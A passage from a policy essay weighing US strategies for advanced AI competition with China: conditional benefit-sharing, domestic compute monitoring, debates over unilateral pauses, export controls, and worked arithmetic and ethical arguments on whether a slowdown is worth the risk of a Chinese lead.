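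RAND suggests making a country's treatment after AGI depend on how it behaved beforehand. For example, the country that builds AGI first could promise to share the benefits with rivals that had complied. If the promise were worth 12 to a rival, and the rival would lose it by committing any violation, certain detection would deter cheating until the last day. But the rival has to believe that the winner will keep its word when nobody can force it to. The promise is more credible if both countries make it early, while either might still finish first.

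The model also gives governments a reason to monitor their own companies first. A government that doesn't know what its AI industry is doing can't prove that the country is complying with an agreement, so RAND recommends domestic registers of computing power, licenses, audits and incident reports. Whether restraint is possible depends on the country that finds openness harder, which could be China, with its secretive government, or the United States, which relies on a voluntary accord.

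The time for pursuing supremacy is also limited. RAND expects AI discoveries to spread quickly to rivals, and chip controls will matter less as China's chip factories improve.

Preparing for a slowdown is still better than doing nothing, and Washington can't join a moratorium today because China hasn't agreed to one. But preparation is useful only if the government knows when to slow down. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists three separate requirements for safety: the ability to develop stronger AI safely, the ability to evaluate its risks, and the ability to restrain it. A government could be well prepared for a slowdown and never begin one, because each new model looked only slightly more dangerous than the last. To avoid that, it could decide in advance which evidence would lead it to slow down. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy also tries to preserve long-term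 options and faces the same problem of deciding when to use them.

### Whether to sacrifice the fallback

People who want a slowdown disagree about how much to rely on a global pause. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues for keeping a fallback in case no global pause comes. The most safety-minded companies would then pause together for as long as their lead over other companies allowed, and use the time for alignment research, helped by AI just short of superintelligence. He opposes "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), in which these companies simply stop, because it gives up the fallback for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause.

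Some rough numbers, again made up, show how large that increase would have to be. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 90 percent with a global pause, 40 percent with a well-executed fallback and 20 percent with neither. If a global pause is 10 percent likely, the overall chance of survival is 45 percent with the fallback in place. If the careful companies stop and the fallback is lost, a global pause has to become about 36 percent likely to keep the overall chance at 45 percent.

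Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company doesn't have to stop for good. It could pause capabilities research, move those staff to safety and product work, and resume training if nobody followed. It would then risk a few months of its lead instead of the whole fallback. This is a better plan than an unconditional stop, and a government could use the same approach with a national slowdown. Irving admits that a conditional pause is not strictly easier to obtain, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were responding. The company would also have to decide when to give up, competitors might wait to see whether it was serious, and its investors would probably want a short trial.

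### Conflicts inside managed competition

Managed competition combines a lead with talks, and the two can work against each other, so it may not keep options open as well as it seems to.

Export controls keep China behind, but they also give Beijing a reason to distrust American proposals. The talks continued after November's limits on renting chips, which suggests that Beijing will discuss AI accidents while under export controls. But that doesn't show Beijing would accept a limit on its best models.

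RAND recommends combining competition with "measured, issue-focused cooperation", so that a dispute over technology need not stop joint work on a shared danger. This should work for preventing misuse by terrorists. It is less likely to work for limiting AI capability, because a treaty would have to count the same computing power that the export controls restrict.

Selling chips could improve relations, but the goodwill would fade before the chips stopped being useful. Chinese companies could use the H200s now in Hong Kong to narrow the American lead for years after a summit. If Washington wants to trade access to chips for a limit on AI, renting China computing power would be safer than selling it hardware, since the United States could end the rental after a violation. For the same reason, Beijing would probably ask for a concession that was harder to take back.

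A larger lead could give the United States more time for safety work or tempt it to speed up. With a six-month lead, an American president might see no realistic prospect of dominating China, but with a two-year lead, advisers could argue that one more push would achieve it. In one model of the race, China is also more likely to cheat on a moratorium if it is far behind. An American government that wants a lead so that it can be cautious therefore has to say how it will use the lead before it has one. It could promise, for example, to use any advantage beyond six months for testing. Since estimates of the gap differ by several months, officials would still argue about whether the lead had passed six months.

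### How bad a Chinese lead would have to be

A slowdown reduces one danger and may increase another. It is worthwhile if

fall in the chance of disaster × harm from disaster > rise in the chance of a Chinese lead × harm from a Chinese lead

Imagine that a slowdown cuts the chance of disaster from 20 to 10 percent but raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 15 percentage points. It is then worthwhile unless a Chinese lead is at least 10 ÷ 15, or two-thirds, as bad as disaster. The answer changes a great deal with the estimates:

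| Fall in the chance of disaster | Rise in the chance of a Chinese lead | How bad a Chinese lead must be for the slowdown not to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 points | Twice as bad as disaster |
| 10 points | 15 points | 67% as bad |
| 10 points | 30 points | 33% as bad |
| 2 points | 15 points | 13% as bad |

Experts disagree sharply about how much harm a Chinese lead would do. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence, because nuclear deterrence keeps the country secure. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, warns that authoritarians could use superintelligence to conquer the world and completely control their own people.

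They are partly describing different events. A Chinese lead of a few months in frontier models would be unwelcome, but the United States has held such a lead over China for years without conquering it. The outcome Aschenbrenner fears would happen only if the lead became decisive. If Chinese domination would be 80 percent as bad as disaster, but only one Chinese lead in five would end in domination, then a Chinese lead is on average about 16 percent as bad as disaster, plus any lesser harm from the other four. For the risk of domination alone to make a Chinese lead two-thirds as bad as disaster, about five leads in six would have to become decisive. An opponent of the slowdown in this example therefore has to believe both that Chinese power would be terrible and that a lead usually becomes permanent power.

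The example also assumes that the fall from 20 to 10 percent covers disasters caused by anyone. If it covers only those caused by American laboratories, and 40 percent of the added Chinese leads would end with China losing control of its AI, the slowdown raises the risk of a disaster caused by China by 6 percentage points. The total risk of disaster then falls by only 4 points, while the chance of a Chinese lead that stays under control rises by 9, so the break-even figure drops from 67 to 44 percent. The example also leaves out a possible benefit of slowing down, which is that it might reduce the danger of a preventive war.

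### Risks to everyone and gains to Americans

The calculation doesn't settle whose harm should count. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) approaches this question using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. Agent-neutral reasons apply to everyone. For example, suffering is bad, so everyone has a reason to reduce it. Agent-relative reasons come from a person's own role, relationships or commitments. An American president has a special duty to protect Americans, but advanced AI also creates a duty to prevent grave harm to people anywhere.

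These duties can lead to different choices. Suppose that Chinese domination would be 80 percent as bad as disaster for an American but 30 percent as bad for the average person elsewhere, and that every added Chinese lead would end in domination. A president who counted only Americans would reject the slowdown in the original example, because 80 percent is above the 67 percent threshold. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so a president who counted everyone equally would put the harm at 32 percent and accept the slowdown.

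Most people exposed to the danger of an American superintelligence have no vote in American elections, which is a strong reason for Washington not to trade their safety for national advantage. Cibralic argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible at all, not simply that foreigners should get more weight in the calculation. In her view, a government may favor its own citizens only within that limit. If the limit on the chance of disaster were 5 percent, no gain in American power could justify a strategy with a 20 percent chance.

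The slowdown in the example, at 10 percent, would also break that limit. A government might then find every available strategy forbidden, and would presumably have to choose the least dangerous one and keep looking for something better. A firm limit also gives officials a reason to produce low estimates, and nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to prove such estimates wrong.

Advocates of supremacy have a more basic reply, which is that a permanent global dictatorship would be an irreversible catastrophe, so Cibralic's principle might require the United States to prevent that too. Much depends on whether a government is more responsible for a disaster it causes than for one it fails to prevent. If it is, the United States shouldn't build a system likely to escape control, even if China is about to do the same. If it is equally responsible for both, a careful American project could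 be permissible when it is the only way to stop a more reckless Chinese one. But that argument relies on the danger to everyone, so it would not justify taking the same risk to make Americans richer or more powerful.
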